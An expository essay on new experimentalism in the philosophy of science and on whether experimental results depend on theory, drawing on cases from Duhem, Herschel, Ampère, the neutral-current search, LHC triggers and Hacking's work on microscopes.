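# New experimentalism and whether experimental results are independent of theory

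## How theory enters experimental evidence

New experimentalism is an approach in the philosophy of science that studies experiment in its own right, not only as a source of data for testing theories. Its proponents hold that scientists can justify many experimental results largely without high-level theory (a general theory of a domain, such as quantum mechanics). The approach developed in the 1980s through the work of the philosopher Ian Hacking, the physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin and the historian of physics Peter Galison. Its slogan, "experiment may have a life of its own", comes from Hacking.

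The slogan responds to a problem from earlier philosophy of science. The logical positivists, who shaped much of the field in the first half of the twentieth century, thought that statements of observation could be separated from statements of theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) gives the example of a mercury thermometer, whose scale a person can read without taking a view on heat transfer. Such readings can then confirm or refute the theory of heat transfer. Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend disagreed, arguing that even a simple thermometer reading depends on the concept of temperature, which belongs to a theory. Philosophers call this dependence of observations or results on theory "theory-ladenness". If it affects all evidence, scientists with rival theories may have no common evidence by which to choose between them.

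The new experimentalists studied how experimenters produce their results, which neither camp had paid much attention to. Hacking asked why biologists trust what they see with microscopes, Franklin collected the strategies physicists use to defend a result, and Galison described theory, experiment and instruments as changing at different times.

Robert Ackermann coined the name "new experimentalism" in 1989 in a review of Franklin's book *The Neglect of Experiment*. Mayo (1994), in *The New Experimentalism, Topical Hypotheses, and Learning from Error*, applied it to a group with differing agendas who all hoped that close study of experiment would offer a middle way between the positivists' easy trust in observation and the pessimism of Kuhn's successors. Simons and Potters, in *We have never been ‘new experimentalists’*, doubt that there was one movement. Later writers give the name mainly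 to Hacking, Franklin and Galison, but in 1988 Hacking also counted sociologists such as Harry Collins and Bruno Latour as philosophers of experiment. For all these people, experiment was a "minimally shared object". They agreed that it deserved study but disagreed about why. Some hoped to settle old disputes about evidence, and others hoped to change how philosophers study science altogether. The name therefore fits a family of claims about experimental results better than it fits a school.

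### What observers look for and what their words mean

Norwood Russell Hanson argued in 1958 that seeing is theory-laden. In his best-known example, Tycho Brahe, who believed that the sun circles the earth, and Johannes Kepler, who believed that the earth circles the sun, watch the dawn together. Tycho sees the sun climb, while Kepler sees the horizon roll away beneath it. Norton (2025), in *The Terminal Obsession*, objects that Hanson conflates a physiological and a psychological sense of "seeing". The objection seems right for the dawn, since the same light reaches both men's eyes and both could agree that the gap between the sun's disc and the horizon is growing.

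A more modest version of Hanson's point survives, because what people believe guides what they look for. Experimenters can even build this selectivity into their equipment. In the early 1970s physicists were searching for neutral currents, a form of the weak interaction in which a neutrino scatters off matter without producing a muon (a heavy relative of the electron). One detector had a trigger that required a muon, because its designers wanted to study events that did produce muons. Galison points out in his history of the search, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, that this design ruled out observing neutral currents. The experimenters changed the trigger only after others had stressed to them how much the search mattered for theory.

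Expectations can also affect what observers report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) recounts a dispute between the laboratories of Ernest Rutherford and Hans Pettersson over whether certain elements emit charged particles under radioactive bombardment. Observers in both laboratories watched a screen for faint flashes. Pettersson's assistants reported flashes from silicon and some other elements, but Rutherford's did not. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited Pettersson's laboratory and had the assistants watch the screen while he secretly switched between the normal setup and one in which no particles could reach it. They reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both. Chadwick could find the fault without a theory of the atomic nucleus because he only needed to know when the path to the screen was blocked.

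Kuhn and Feyerabend's argument concerns language, so more careful observation would not answer it. Suppose two chemists with different theories of heat both write "the temperature is 40 degrees". If a theory of heat fixes what "temperature" means, the two have made different claims in the same words, and neither can offer the reading to the other as neutral evidence. Norton considers Feyerabend's version the most rigorous of the arguments for theory-ladenness, but he thinks Feyerabend exaggerates the problem. Every description uses some theoretical vocabulary, but this causes trouble only when that vocabulary is in dispute, and scientists can usually find a description that avoids the disputed terms. Norton's historical case is the choice between Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory of electrodynamics and special relativity. Einstein identified the experiments that favored his theory and could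 describe them without any term that prejudged the choice.

The two chemists could likewise report only that "the mercury stands at the fortieth mark". But that observation doesn't bear on any theory of heat until somebody adds what the mark indicates, which again requires theory.

### From a reading to a result

The French physicist Pierre Duhem examined this step half a century before Hanson. In one of his examples, a visitor enters a laboratory and sees a table holding a battery, silk-wrapped copper wire, small cups of mercury, coils, and an iron bar with a mirror attached. A man is pushing metal pegs into holes. The bar swings, and the mirror casts a band of light that moves back and forth along a celluloid ruler. The visitor can follow the light as well as anyone. But if he asks what the man is doing, the man will say he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil, not studying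 the swings of an iron bar. If the visitor asks what that has to do with the light, the man will tell him to take a course in electricity.

Duhem concludes that a physics experiment has two parts, observing facts and interpreting them. Observation takes attention and good eyesight, and the laboratory boy may be better at it than the director. Interpretation takes the physicist from the moving light to the resistance he publishes. For this he needs one law that connects the swing of the bar with the current in the wire and another that connects the current with the resistance.

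An experimental result can depend on a long chain of theories. When Victor Regnault studied how gases compress, he and his assistants saw mercury touch a line on a tube, but his report gives the volume of the gas. To work out the volume from the mark, he had to gauge the tube. This relied on the mechanics of the balance and on the density of mercury at the temperature of the room, which he needed the law of mercury's expansion to calculate. Physicists had established that law with an apparatus that included a telescope, so they had also relied on optics.

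Henri Poincaré thought this exaggerated the importance of a change of language, since the physicist only restates the raw fact in convenient terms, as one might translate a French sentence into German. Duhem answered that no single raw fact corresponds to the physicist's statement. For example, a physicist may report that the voltage of a gas battery rises by a certain amount when the pressure rises by a certain amount. One physicist can raise the pressure by pouring mercury into a tube and another by working a hydraulic press, and each can choose among different gauges and voltmeters. What they see may look nothing alike. They have done the same experiment only according to the theories that connect all these devices with pressure and voltage.

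This has a consequence for testing, which Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, draws out. Call the hypothesis under test H, and call A₁ to Aₙ the other assumptions that the physicist needs in order to derive a prediction O and to read the instruments. The reasoning then runs:

If H and A₁ and … and Aₙ are all true, then O will occur.
O does not occur.
So H and A₁ and … and Aₙ are not all true.

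The physicist learns that the set contains at least one false member. Logic alone does not identify it.

Duhem's main example comes from optics. F. E. Neumann held that the vibration in a ray of polarized light runs parallel to the plane of polarization. Otto Wiener set out to refute him with an experiment in which a suitably polarized beam reflected off a glass plate at 45 degrees and interfered with its own reflection. If Neumann was right, Wiener reasoned, this should produce alternating dark and light bands parallel to the surface. No bands appeared. But Wiener had also assumed, among other things, that the intensity of light at a point depends on the mean kinetic energy of the vibration there. Poincaré showed that if intensity is measured by the mean potential energy instead, a physicist can accept Wiener's observation and keep Neumann's hypothesis.

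Even an experiment that many thought decisive leaves room to keep a hypothesis by changing the assumptions around it. Newton's theory of light as a stream of projectiles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. In Duhem's view, Foucault refuted Newton's system as a whole, including its assumptions about how water attracts and repels the projectiles, but not the bare idea that light consists of projectiles. Physicists who cared enough could have built a different system on that idea. A physicist with a faulty theory is like a doctor who has to infer the seat of an illness from disorders of the whole body, unlike a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and inspect each wheel.

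Duhem's logic is sound, but some later writers concluded too much from it. It does not show that all the assumptions are equally doubtful, or that none of them can be checked separately by other means. Duhem himself wrote that the physicist's conclusion is as good as his confidence in everything else he used. The new experimentalists asked where that confidence comes from, and much of their work supports the view that experimenters can often check assumptions one at a time, as Duhem's watchmaker examines the parts of a watch, more than Duhem allowed.

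### Levels of theory and circular tests

"Theory" in these arguments covers things of very different scope. When Bernard Katz recorded electrical activity in nerve fibers, the general laws of electricity were high-level theory, and his account of how a galvanometer turns a current into a deflection was a theory of the apparatus. He also had working knowledge of his own laboratory, some of which involved no theory of nerves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the heavy footsteps of his teacher A. V. Hill on the stairs shook the equipment, and Katz could easily tell when his instruments were responding to them and not to the nerve.

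A mistake at any of these levels can spoil a result, and in this sense all instrument readings are theory-laden. But a spoiled result is not the same as a circular one, and the mercury thermometer shows the difference. To make one, mark the length of the mercury column in melting ice (L₀) and in boiling water (L₁₀₀) and divide the distance evenly, so that a column of length L gives the temperature

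T = 100 × (L − L₀) / (L₁₀₀ − L₀).

The formula assumes that mercury expands by equal amounts for equal rises in temperature. If someone uses the thermometer to test whether mercury expands evenly, the test is worthless, because the formula guarantees that a plot of length against temperature will be a straight line however mercury behaves. A nurse who uses the same thermometer on a patient relies on the same assumption, and if it is false, her reading will be somewhat off. But the assumption doesn't settle in advance whether the patient has a fever.

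The nurse's result, unlike the first experimenter's, is independent of the tested theory, meaning that nothing she uses to get the result assumes the claim she is testing. A result can be independent of one theory but not of another. A theory used to get a result can also be independent of the claim under test and still be wrong.

Duhem partly drew this distinction. He saw no logical difficulty in what he called experiments of application, such as measuring a battery's voltage to light a bulb, where no one is trying to test the laws of electricity. Physiologists, he observed, borrow their thermometers and galvanometers from physics and so trust the physicists' theories. Physicists must trust their own theories instead, but Duhem thought this difference logically unimportant, since an experimental result in either science rests on "an act of faith in a whole group of theories". The difference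 matters a good deal for circularity, however, because a physiologist who tests a claim about nerves with a galvanometer does not assume that claim by using the instrument. A physicist who uses optical instruments to test a claim in optics may well be assuming it, and has to check. Wiener's experiment falls between these cases. He did not assume the denial of Neumann's hypothesis, but his measure of intensity came from the same body of optics and was open to dispute along with it.

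The search for neutral currents gives a modern case with numbers. Mayo takes the data from Galison's history. A collaboration of physicists from Harvard, Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and Fermilab recorded 54 events without a visible muon and 56 with one. Events without muons were what neutral currents should produce. But a muon that left at a wide angle would miss the spectrometer, and its event would look just like a neutral current. That would be an artifact, an apparent result that comes from the instrument and not from the object of study. So the Harvard group wrote a computer simulation of how muons escape, which led to an estimate of 24 events from this cause. The observed ratio of muonless to muon events exceeded the expected ratio by

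54/56 − 24/56 ≈ 0.536,

and the standard deviation, the usual unit for the spread of chance results, was

(24/56) × √(1/24 + 1/56) ≈ 0.105.

The excess was therefore about 5.1 standard deviations, far beyond what escaping muons would produce by chance.

This calculation used a lot of theory about muons, the geometry of the detector, and probability, but none of that theory assumed that neutral currents exist. The physicists calculated what they would have recorded if there were none. Their answer would have been wrong if the simulation had underestimated the number of escaping muons, but the true number would have had to be more than twice the estimate to account for all 54 events. The calculation dealt with only one artifact, and Mayo notes that the full argument took years and many such steps.

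Mayo concludes from the case that, in general, people learn that an error is absent only to the extent that they used a procedure very likely to detect it if it were there, and found nothing. This rule partly answers Duhem, because experimenters can look for particular errors beforehand instead of waiting for a prediction to fail and then wondering which of their assumptions to blame.

### Three readings of the slogan

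Mayo separates three claims that people make when they say that experiment has a life of its own. The first is that experimenters often aim to do something other than test or fill out a theory, such as check instruments, estimate accuracy, or tell a real effect from an artifact. This is the weakest of the three claims, and Duhem could have accepted it. It describes what experimenters do and leaves open whether their results should be believed.

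The next claim, that experimenters can justify their data independently of theory, is much stronger. In her fuller wording, Mayo claims only that whatever theory the evidence carries need not disqualify it as a basis for experimental arguments. She does not say that the evidence is free of theory, and the thermometer and the coil count against that view. The defensible claim is that experimenters can often support a result with theory of the apparatus and working knowledge, without the high-level theory that the result bears on. Whether they did so has to be settled case by case.

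A final claim is that scientists keep experimental knowledge when they replace their theories. Galison, whom Mayo quotes, speaks of "a stubbornness not easily canceled by theory change". The strength of this claim depends on what is supposed to survive. Ackermann, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, remarks that an instrument that reads 2 in the presence of some phenomenon will still read 2 after a change of theory, even if physicists come to think that the 2 indicates something else. That is true, but it is a rather weak claim. Likewise, the visitor in Duhem's laboratory would see the same moving light whatever happened to the theory of electricity. The claim is strong when it covers the result as the physicist states it, which is the resistance of the coil rather than the position of the light on the ruler.

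One of these claims can be true while another is false. An experimenter with no theory to test may still trust an instrument because of a bad theory of how it works, so independence of aims does not guarantee independence of justification. Survival does not guarantee it either, since scientists might keep a result out of habit, or because they built the new theory around it. The inference from independence of justification to survival is better, because abandoning a theory takes no support away from a result whose support never included that theory. The philosophical interest of the slogan therefore depends mostly on the claim about justification.

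Mayo argues that the new experimentalists fell short here because they described many cases in which experimenters achieved independence from high-level theory but gave no general account of how it is done. She proposes building one from ordinary statistical methods, such as the significance test in the neutral-current case. She acknowledges that these methods are limited because researchers must already know something about how a given artifact could produce their results. The Harvard group could calculate its 24 events only because it knew how muons get out of a detector.

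## Experiments done without a theory to test

Even when experimenters are not testing a theory, they may need one before they can start. In chapter 9 of *Representing and Intervening* (1983), Hacking distinguishes a weak and a strong thesis about how experiment depends on theory. The weak thesis is that an experimenter must have some ideas about nature and the apparatus. Someone who tampered with things at random and could not interpret what happened would learn almost nothing, and Hacking thinks nobody disputes this. The strong thesis, which he rejects, is that an experiment matters only if it tests a theory about the phenomenon under study.

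The chemist Justus von Liebig held something close to the strong thesis. He compared an experiment with no theory before it to a child's rattle, which makes noise but not music. Hacking offers a counterexample from an earlier chemist, Humphry Davy. Davy noticed bubbles on the green threads of a water plant, collected the gas in an upturned wine glass, and found that a taper burned more brightly in it than in air. He thought the bubbles were worth collecting and knew which gas makes a flame brighter, but he had no theory of plants that the result could have refuted.

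A follower of Liebig might answer that Davy's idea about the bubbles was itself a theory. But if every hunch counts as a theory, the strong thesis is hardly stronger than the weak one. The dispute is interesting only if "theory" means an account of the phenomenon from which the experimenter could have derived the result.

### Herschel and the heat beyond the red

Hacking's fuller example is William Herschel, the astronomer who discovered Uranus. When Herschel looked at the sun through telescopes fitted with colored glasses, he noticed that some glasses gave him a sensation of heat with little light, while others let through plenty of light and hardly any heat. At this point he was relying on his eyes and skin. He wanted better glasses, and he guessed that the colors in sunlight might differ in their power to heat.

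In 1800 Herschel tested the guess with a prism. He let one color at a time fall on the bulb of a thermometer and kept other thermometers just outside the beam to measure how much the surroundings warmed. Red light raised the thermometer by 6⅞ degrees Fahrenheit, green by 3¼ and violet by 2. He had to assume that a prism sorts sunlight by color, as Newton had taught, and that a rising thermometer indicates heat. Both assumptions belong to the theory of the apparatus, and neither implies that red should heat more than violet.

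The heating was still increasing where the visible spectrum ended, so Herschel suspected that the hottest part might lie beyond the red. He put a thermometer half an inch past the last visible light, and it rose by 6½ degrees in ten minutes. This time he assumed that the trend in his readings continued past the visible spectrum, and that a prism bends whatever carries the heat much as it bends light. His reason for putting the thermometer there came from his earlier measurements, not from a theory of heat.

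Theory played a larger part in his next step. Herschel believed, like Newton, that light consists of particles. He first supposed that the sun sends out a single range of rays, and that the eye responds to one part of it and the sense of heat to another, overlapping part. He therefore compared how light and heat reflect, how they refract, and how much of each passes through various materials. If they were the same rays, a material should stop both to the same degree. He found that this was not so and concluded that light and heat were different, though later physicists returned to his first idea.

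This last step tested a hypothesis. The work with the prism did so only if "some colors may heat more than others" counts as a theory of radiant heat. Hacking observes that even Herschel's belief in particles had little effect on the details of his research. His main difficulties were practical, because physicists had decent methods for measuring light and almost none for measuring radiant heat. The heating beyond the red didn't depend on whether he was right about particles or about the identity of light and heat.

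### Ampère's needle

Hacking showed that experimenters can work without a theory to test, but not how they can do so methodically. The historian Friedrich Steinle tried to explain this with the notion of exploratory experiments, which systematically vary conditions to find regularities without testing a theory of the phenomenon. Karaca (2016), in *A case study in experimental exploration*, quotes Steinle's view that such work typically occurs in periods when scientists have no well-formed theory, or no concepts, that they regard as reliable. Their goal is to learn which conditions influence an effect and which are essential to it, and to find terms for stating the regularity.

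One of Steinle's main cases comes from 1820. That summer Hans Christian Ørsted announced that a wire connected to a battery turns a magnetic needle placed near it. Physicists usually explained electric and magnetic effects by attraction and repulsion along the straight line between two bodies, but Ørsted's needle turned crosswise to the wire.

André-Marie Ampère took up the subject in September. The earth's magnetism also acts on a compass needle, so he built an "astatic" needle, mounted so that the earth could not turn it. He then varied the strength and polarity of the battery and the length and material of the needle. Most of all he varied the needle's position, putting it above, below and to either side of the wire, with the arrangement set both horizontally and vertically.

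Once the earth's influence was removed, the needle settled at right angles to the wire. The direction of its north pole was harder to state. Suppose the current runs from south to north. The north pole then turns west if the needle is below the wire, east if it is above, and down if it is on the east side. Each position seems to need its own rule, and turning the wire changes all the rules.

Ampère covered every position with one rule. If a person lay along the wire, facing the needle, with the current entering at the feet and leaving at the head, the north pole would always turn toward the person's left. To state this rule, Ampère needed the concept of the left and right of a current, which earlier theories of electricity did not contain. He also found that a needle near the battery turned, and he came to think of the current as running in a closed circuit through both the battery and the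 wire.

This is good evidence against the strong thesis. Nobody could have derived Ampère's rule beforehand, because nobody yet had the terms to state it. Steinle adds that exploratory experiments need instruments that allow many variations and outcomes, whereas experimenters who test a prediction usually design their instruments for a single effect.

The exploratory phase was short, however. Within weeks Ampère was arguing that magnets contain electric currents and building coils to support the claim. The case shows that an investigation can begin without a theory of its phenomenon, but not that investigators can, or would want to, continue that way for long.

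Richard Burian's study of Jean Brachet's work, which Karaca summarizes, provides an example from biology. Brachet and his coworkers used many techniques to locate the nucleic acids in cells and to compare what happened at different concentrations and times. They distinguished the types of nucleic acid without relying on any particular hypothesis about what each one did.

### A discovery against accepted theory

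Herschel and Ampère had little theory to contradict, but physicists already had a successful theory of superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, before the discovery of high-temperature superconductivity. The theory, published in 1957, explains superconductivity by crystal vibrations that bind electrons into pairs. Many physicists inferred from it that superconductivity could not occur much above 30 kelvin, or about −243 °C. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, working at an IBM laboratory near Zurich, reported signs of superconductivity at around that temperature in a copper oxide, a kind of material few had thought to test. Within a year other groups had found superconductivity above 90 kelvin in a related compound.

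Galison (1988), in *Philosophy in the Laboratory*, describes this research as proceeding within an experimental tradition but against accepted theory. To pass that tradition's tests for superconductivity, a material had to lose all electrical resistance and expel a magnetic field. These tests depend on theories of how the instruments work, but not on any view about what binds the electrons. Physicists could therefore establish that the new materials were superconductors while disagreeing about why.

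Bednorz and Müller turned to oxides partly because of a hypothesis about how electrons in such crystals distort their surroundings. Their work therefore counts against the claim that accepted theory limits what experimenters can find, but it is a poor example of research with no theory at all, for which Herschel and Ampère are better examples.

### How much theory is left

The philosopher Michael Heidelberger argues that experiments are basically free of theory when experimenters use their instruments causally, to find out what changes when they change something else. He distinguishes these instruments from ones whose readings get their meaning from a theory, such as Duhem's galvanometer when a physicist uses it to report a resistance in ohms. Ampère's needle was a causal instrument, because he could see it turn when he connected the battery, whatever he thought electricity was.

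But an experimenter who wants to show that one thing changes with another has to decide which other conditions to hold fixed. Ampère cancelled the earth's influence because he already knew that the earth acts on magnets. He varied the needle's position and length, but had no reason to vary the day of the week. Repeated trials also never agree exactly, so the experimenter has to judge whether the differences come from the instrument or from the thing under study. These decisions all rely on prior beliefs about nature, so Heidelberger's phrase "free of theory" is too strong if it means free of all such beliefs. Ampère had beliefs of this kind, but he lacked an account of how a current acts on a magnet.

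In *The Strong and Weak Senses of Theory-Ladenness of Experimentation*, Karaca (2013) distinguishes two ways an experiment can be theory-laden. It is theory-laden in the weak sense if the experimenters rely on background theories, such as quantum field theory, that cover a large class of phenomena. It is theory-laden in the strong sense if a particular account of the phenomenon guides the experiment throughout, typically to confirm what that account implies. An experiment can be theory-laden in the weak sense and still be exploratory.

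Karaca gives an example of each from particle physics. In experiments that scattered protons off protons, physicists relied on Regge pole theory, an account of how such particles interact, from the design of the apparatus to the interpretation of the data. Between 1967 and 1973, physicists at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center fired electrons at protons hard enough to break them up, without an established theory of what was inside a proton. They varied the energy and the angle and discovered "scaling", a regularity in which certain measured quantities depend on a ratio of two variables and hardly at all on each variable separately. This discovery was a decisive step toward the present theory of the strong force. But the line between Karaca's two senses is not sharp in practice, because even here a theorist, James Bjorken, had suggested the ratio to the experimenters.

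Norton's reply to Feyerabend, that scientists can usually avoid disputed terms, applies to Ampère as well. Instead of mentioning a "current", he could have said which end of the wire he had joined to which terminal of the battery. Franklin (2015), in *The Theory-Ladenness of Experiment*, uses the same device for a much harder case, the choice between Newton's mechanics and Einstein's, in which "mass" has different meanings. Put a compressed spring between two balls, release it, and keep the pair if they fly apart at equal speeds. Then leave one ball at rest and fire the other at it with velocity v, so that they bounce apart without losing energy. In Newton's mechanics the velocities v₁ and v₂ afterward satisfy

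v = v₁ + v₂ and v² = v₁² + v₂².

Squaring the first equation gives v² = v₁² + v₂² + 2v₁·v₂, so v₁·v₂ must be zero and, unless the collision is head-on, the balls separate at 90 degrees. In Einstein's mechanics the angle is smaller. Both sides can follow the instructions and measure the angle without agreeing on what mass is. (For protons, the angle is smaller than 90 degrees.)

Franklin thinks arguments like this one solve the philosophical problem of theory-ladenness. He also describes the practical problem that, without a theory, people may fail to see that a result matters. He does not think scientists can remove this problem completely.

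His main example began in 1928, when Richard Cox and his colleagues scattered electrons twice from metal targets. Physicists expected the first scattering to polarize the electrons, or line up their spins, and the second to reveal this by sending unequal numbers forward and backward. Cox's group instead found a difference between left and right. Shortly afterward Nevill Mott used Paul Dirac's theory of the electron to predict a forward–backward difference of about 10 percent, and experimenters looked for it during the 1930s. They weren't interested in the left–right difference, and nobody tried to reproduce it except Carl Chase, a graduate student who worked with Cox. According to Franklin, even Cox and his colleagues had forgotten the result by the early 1940s. In 1957 Chien-Shiung Wu and her collaborators showed that some nuclear processes distinguish left from right, which physicists had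 thought impossible. Cox's result had been evidence for this almost thirty years earlier.

This is a more serious difficulty for new experimentalism than the fact that Ampère knew about the earth's magnetism. If a phenomenon, in Hacking's sense, is a regular effect that people can reproduce, then somebody has to think it worth reproducing, and theory often determines that judgment. But the case does not restore the strong thesis, because Cox's group obtained its result without a theory that predicted it, and the result was evidence about nature whether or not anyone noticed. The choice of equipment also contributed to the neglect. Cox had used electrons from a radioactive source, which have the property that produces the effect. Later experimenters used heated filaments, which gave stronger and steadier beams, and would probably not have found the effect even if they had looked for it.

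Two further arguments concern work done before the final result. *Theory-laden experimentation* (2013) argues that scientists may use theory to judge which data are reliable, so that theory can affect the evidence before anyone compares the two. Perovic (2011), in *Theory-Ladenness of Observation in the Experimental Context*, argues that the design of the apparatus and the stages of detection often determine how far the data will depend on theory, long before the analysis begins. The muon trigger in the neutral-current experiment was a small example of this, and physicists now do it on a far larger scale.

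### Collisions that nobody records

The Large Hadron Collider, at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, sends bunches of protons through each other up to 40 million times a second. Physicists call the record of one crossing an "event", and they cannot store nearly that many. As the collider runs, an automatic system called a trigger selects which events to keep at ATLAS, one of the collider's two general-purpose detectors, and permanently discards the rest.

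Karaca reports that in the collider's first running period, three stages reduced the 40 million events a second to about 100,000, then 2,000, then 200, so ATLAS kept about one event in 200,000 overall. The current system has two stages. In the running period that began in 2022, the first stage, in electronic hardware, passed about 100,000 events a second, and the second, in software, kept roughly 3,000. That is fifteen times as many as in the first period, or about one event in 13,000.

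Physicists base the selection criteria largely on the Standard Model (the established theory of elementary particles) and proposed extensions of it. The Standard Model implies that a Higgs boson can decay into two photons. A sample list of criteria from the detector's design stage therefore includes events with at least two isolated photons, each with an energy across the beam of at least 20 GeV. (A GeV, or billion electronvolts, is roughly the energy equivalent of a proton's mass.) Supersymmetry, one of the extensions, adds a partner for every known particle. In a common version, the lightest partner escapes the detector, so the momentum measured across the beam doesn't balance. The list therefore also includes events with a jet of particles and at least 70 GeV of "missing" energy.

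So the physicists use the theories they want to test to decide which data to keep. This would be circular if the selection guaranteed the result, but for the Higgs boson it did not. Ordinary processes also produce large numbers of photon pairs. For each pair, physicists calculate the mass of a particle that could have produced it,

m = √(2E₁E₂(1 − cos θ)),

where E₁ and E₂ are the photons' energies, θ is the angle between them, and the units are such that the speed of light is 1. If there were no Higgs boson, the masses would form a smooth curve. In 2012 physicists found a bump near 125 GeV. The trigger had assumed where a Higgs boson would show up if it existed, and left open whether it did.

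The greater danger is that the trigger will discard something nobody predicted. Franklin observes that the selection rests on the assumption that new physics will resemble known physics. If it doesn't, ATLAS may discard the evidence. Physicists who suspect that their selection has distorted a result usually vary the criteria and see whether the result changes, but they can't do this with events they never stored. When a search at the collider finds nothing, the result therefore applies only to processes whose events the trigger could have kept.

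Some trigger criteria are deliberately broad. One accepts any event with at least 200 GeV of missing energy, and another accepts any event with a total of at least 1,000 GeV across the beam. Karaca notes that these criteria are not necessarily motivated by specific predictions. The ATLAS group also looks for features that many proposed theories share, such as heavy particles that decay into fast-moving fragments, and selects events with those features. A trigger built this way can catch a particle that none of the theories describes correctly, as long as it has the shared feature.

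Low-energy events are too common for the system to record them all. ATLAS therefore "prescales" them, keeping only a fixed fraction of those that meet the criterion. It also saves a small unfiltered sample of events. These methods work much better for common surprises than for rare ones. If ATLAS keeps one low-energy event in 1,000, an unknown process that occurs 50,000 times will leave about 50 events in the data, while one that occurs 100 times will most likely leave none.

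Since 2024, CMS, the other general-purpose detector, has also used a neural network in its trigger. Its physicists trained the network on unselected collisions, and it flags events that look different from them. The physicists don't have to guess what new physics looks like, but an event still has to differ from ordinary ones in a way the network can detect. Other physicists search the stored data for departures from the Standard Model without a particular rival theory in mind. Beauchemin and Staley count these searches as exploratory experiments, although no existing account of such experiments fits them. The searches are also limited, because the stored data include only events that passed the trigger.

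Karaca concludes that the selection at ATLAS is exploratory. He calls a procedure exploratory if it widens the range of possible outcomes, and the physicists did this by combining criteria from many theories with broad criteria. He is right that theory can widen a search as well as narrow it, since a trigger that selected events at random would almost never catch a Higgs boson. But calling the selection exploratory stretches Steinle's term a good deal. Ampère could go back to his needle and vary a condition he had overlooked, whereas physicists at ATLAS can add a criterion for future collisions but cannot apply it to those they have already discarded.

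## Trusting an instrument by using it and comparing it with others

Ampère could see his needle turn without an instrument, but a biologist needs a microscope to see inside a cell, and she has to judge whether a shape in the image belongs to the cell or is an artifact. In *Microscopes*, a chapter of *Representing and Intervening*, Hacking argues that biologists trust their microscopes mainly because they have learned to handle specimens under them and because microscopes that work in different ways agree. He thinks optics matters much less. If biologists could identify artifacts only by relying on optics, everything people learn from microscopes would depend on the theory of how they work.

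### A new theory of an old instrument

People used microscopes for more than two centuries before anyone understood how they work. Most assumed that a microscope bends light the way a magnifying glass does, so that each point of the specimen has its own point in the image. In 1873 the German physicist Ernst Abbe showed that this is wrong for fine detail.

Abbe considered a specimen with evenly spaced parallel lines, such as the markings on a diatom (a microscopic alga). Because light is a wave, the lines diffract it. Some light passes straight through, and the rest leaves in separate beams on either side, at angles that grow as the lines get closer together. The image forms when these beams meet again and interfere. A lens that catches only the direct light therefore gives an image without lines, however much it magnifies. It must also catch at least the first diffracted beam. If the light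 falls straight on the specimen, the finest spacing that a lens can show is

d = λ / (n sin θ),

where λ is the wavelength, θ is the widest angle at which the lens collects light, and n is the refractive index of whatever lies between specimen and lens. For green light of 550 nanometers (billionths of a meter) and a lens that collects light up to 60 degrees, d is about 635 nanometers in air. With oil of refractive index 1.5 in the gap, it falls to about 423.

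Some microscopists found Abbe's theory hard to accept. A president of the Royal Microscopical Society concluded from it that microscopic vision cannot be compared with ordinary vision, and a standard American textbook repeated his remark for years. But biologists went on believing most of what they had seen. Hacking observes that they had been right about much of it, though they had the wrong theory of why. For a while, even manufacturers could build good microscopes without Abbe's theory. As late as 1910, the best English microscopes, which craftsmen had developed largely by trial and error, performed at least as well as those of Abbe's own firm, Zeiss.

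Hacking takes a second example from the philosopher Heinz Post. Early pictures of large molecules came from the field emission microscope, and physicists first thought the pictures showed something like the molecules' shadows. They later decided that the pictures came from diffraction, but nobody stopped believing them.

These cases show that people's trust did not come from the theory they gave up. But in each case the new theory also implied that the old images were roughly right, so it gave nobody a reason to withdraw that trust. Abbe's theory did give reasons to distrust some fine detail. For example, if a mask blocks the first diffracted beams but lets through the direct light and the second ones, the image shows twice as many lines as the specimen has. Confidence without theory had also misled people before. Into the 1860s microscopists argued over whether the globules they saw in living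 material were real, when in fact the globules were artifacts. The anatomist Xavier Bichat had banned microscopes from his laboratory in 1800, and Hacking thinks he was right at the time.

Hacking's main claim is about the people who use microscopes, not those who design them. Hardly any biologists know enough optics to satisfy a physicist. Some microscopes put false fringes around objects, and a biologist can learn from experience to ignore them without knowing what causes them. Hacking adds that whatever physics enters her work has nothing to do with the cells she is studying. This second point is easier to defend than the first, because it requires only independence from the theory being tested, which a biologist can have even if she relies on a good deal of optics.

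### Interfering with the specimen

Beginners see very little through a microscope. Hacking says that a philosopher who has never dissected a fruit fly under a microscope can't tell its salivary gland from a speck of dust. People learn to see with a microscope by moving things about and watching what changes, as a scuba diver learns to see under water by swimming around.

Hacking's example is microinjection. The experimenter makes a fine glass needle under the microscope and pushes it through the wall of a cell. She then turns a screw on a plunger large enough to see and hold, and watches fluid come out of the needle's tip inside the cell. Sometimes the cell bursts, and she has to start again. She can feel what her hand is doing, and the image changes when and where she expects. This would be hard to explain if the image had nothing to do with the cell.

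Microinjection gives reason to believe that the part of the cell the needle reaches is real. It gives less reason to believe that a faint speck elsewhere in the same image is real, since the speck could still be an artifact.

Hacking applies the idea to objects in physics that nobody can see. He describes an experiment in which physicists looked for free quarks by measuring the electric charge on a small ball of niobium. They adjusted the charge by spraying the ball with electrons or with positrons, the electron's positively charged counterparts. Hacking argues that once experimenters can use electrons as a tool to investigate something else, they have the best possible reason to think that electrons exist. They don't have to accept any particular theory of the electron as true. Philosophers call this position entity realism. Critics object that nobody can aim electrons at anything without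 believing some theory about them. Hacking replies that the experimenter needs to know only a few of the electron's causal properties, such as its charge, and that people with different theories of the electron can agree on those.

### The same dots in two microscopes

Hacking's best-known argument comes from his own first experience in a laboratory. Blood platelets (cell fragments that help blood clot) show small dots under a low-power electron microscope. Biologists call them "dense bodies", which means only that they are dense enough to show up in a beam of electrons. Hacking's teacher, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that they were artifacts.

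The test used slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid whose squares carry letters. The experimenters photographed the slices with the electron microscope, chose those with striking patterns of dots, applied a fluorescent stain, and looked at them with a fluorescence microscope, which records the light the stain gives off. They used the letters to find the same part of the same cell in both pictures. The dots were in the same places, and Skaer knew within five minutes that he had been wrong.

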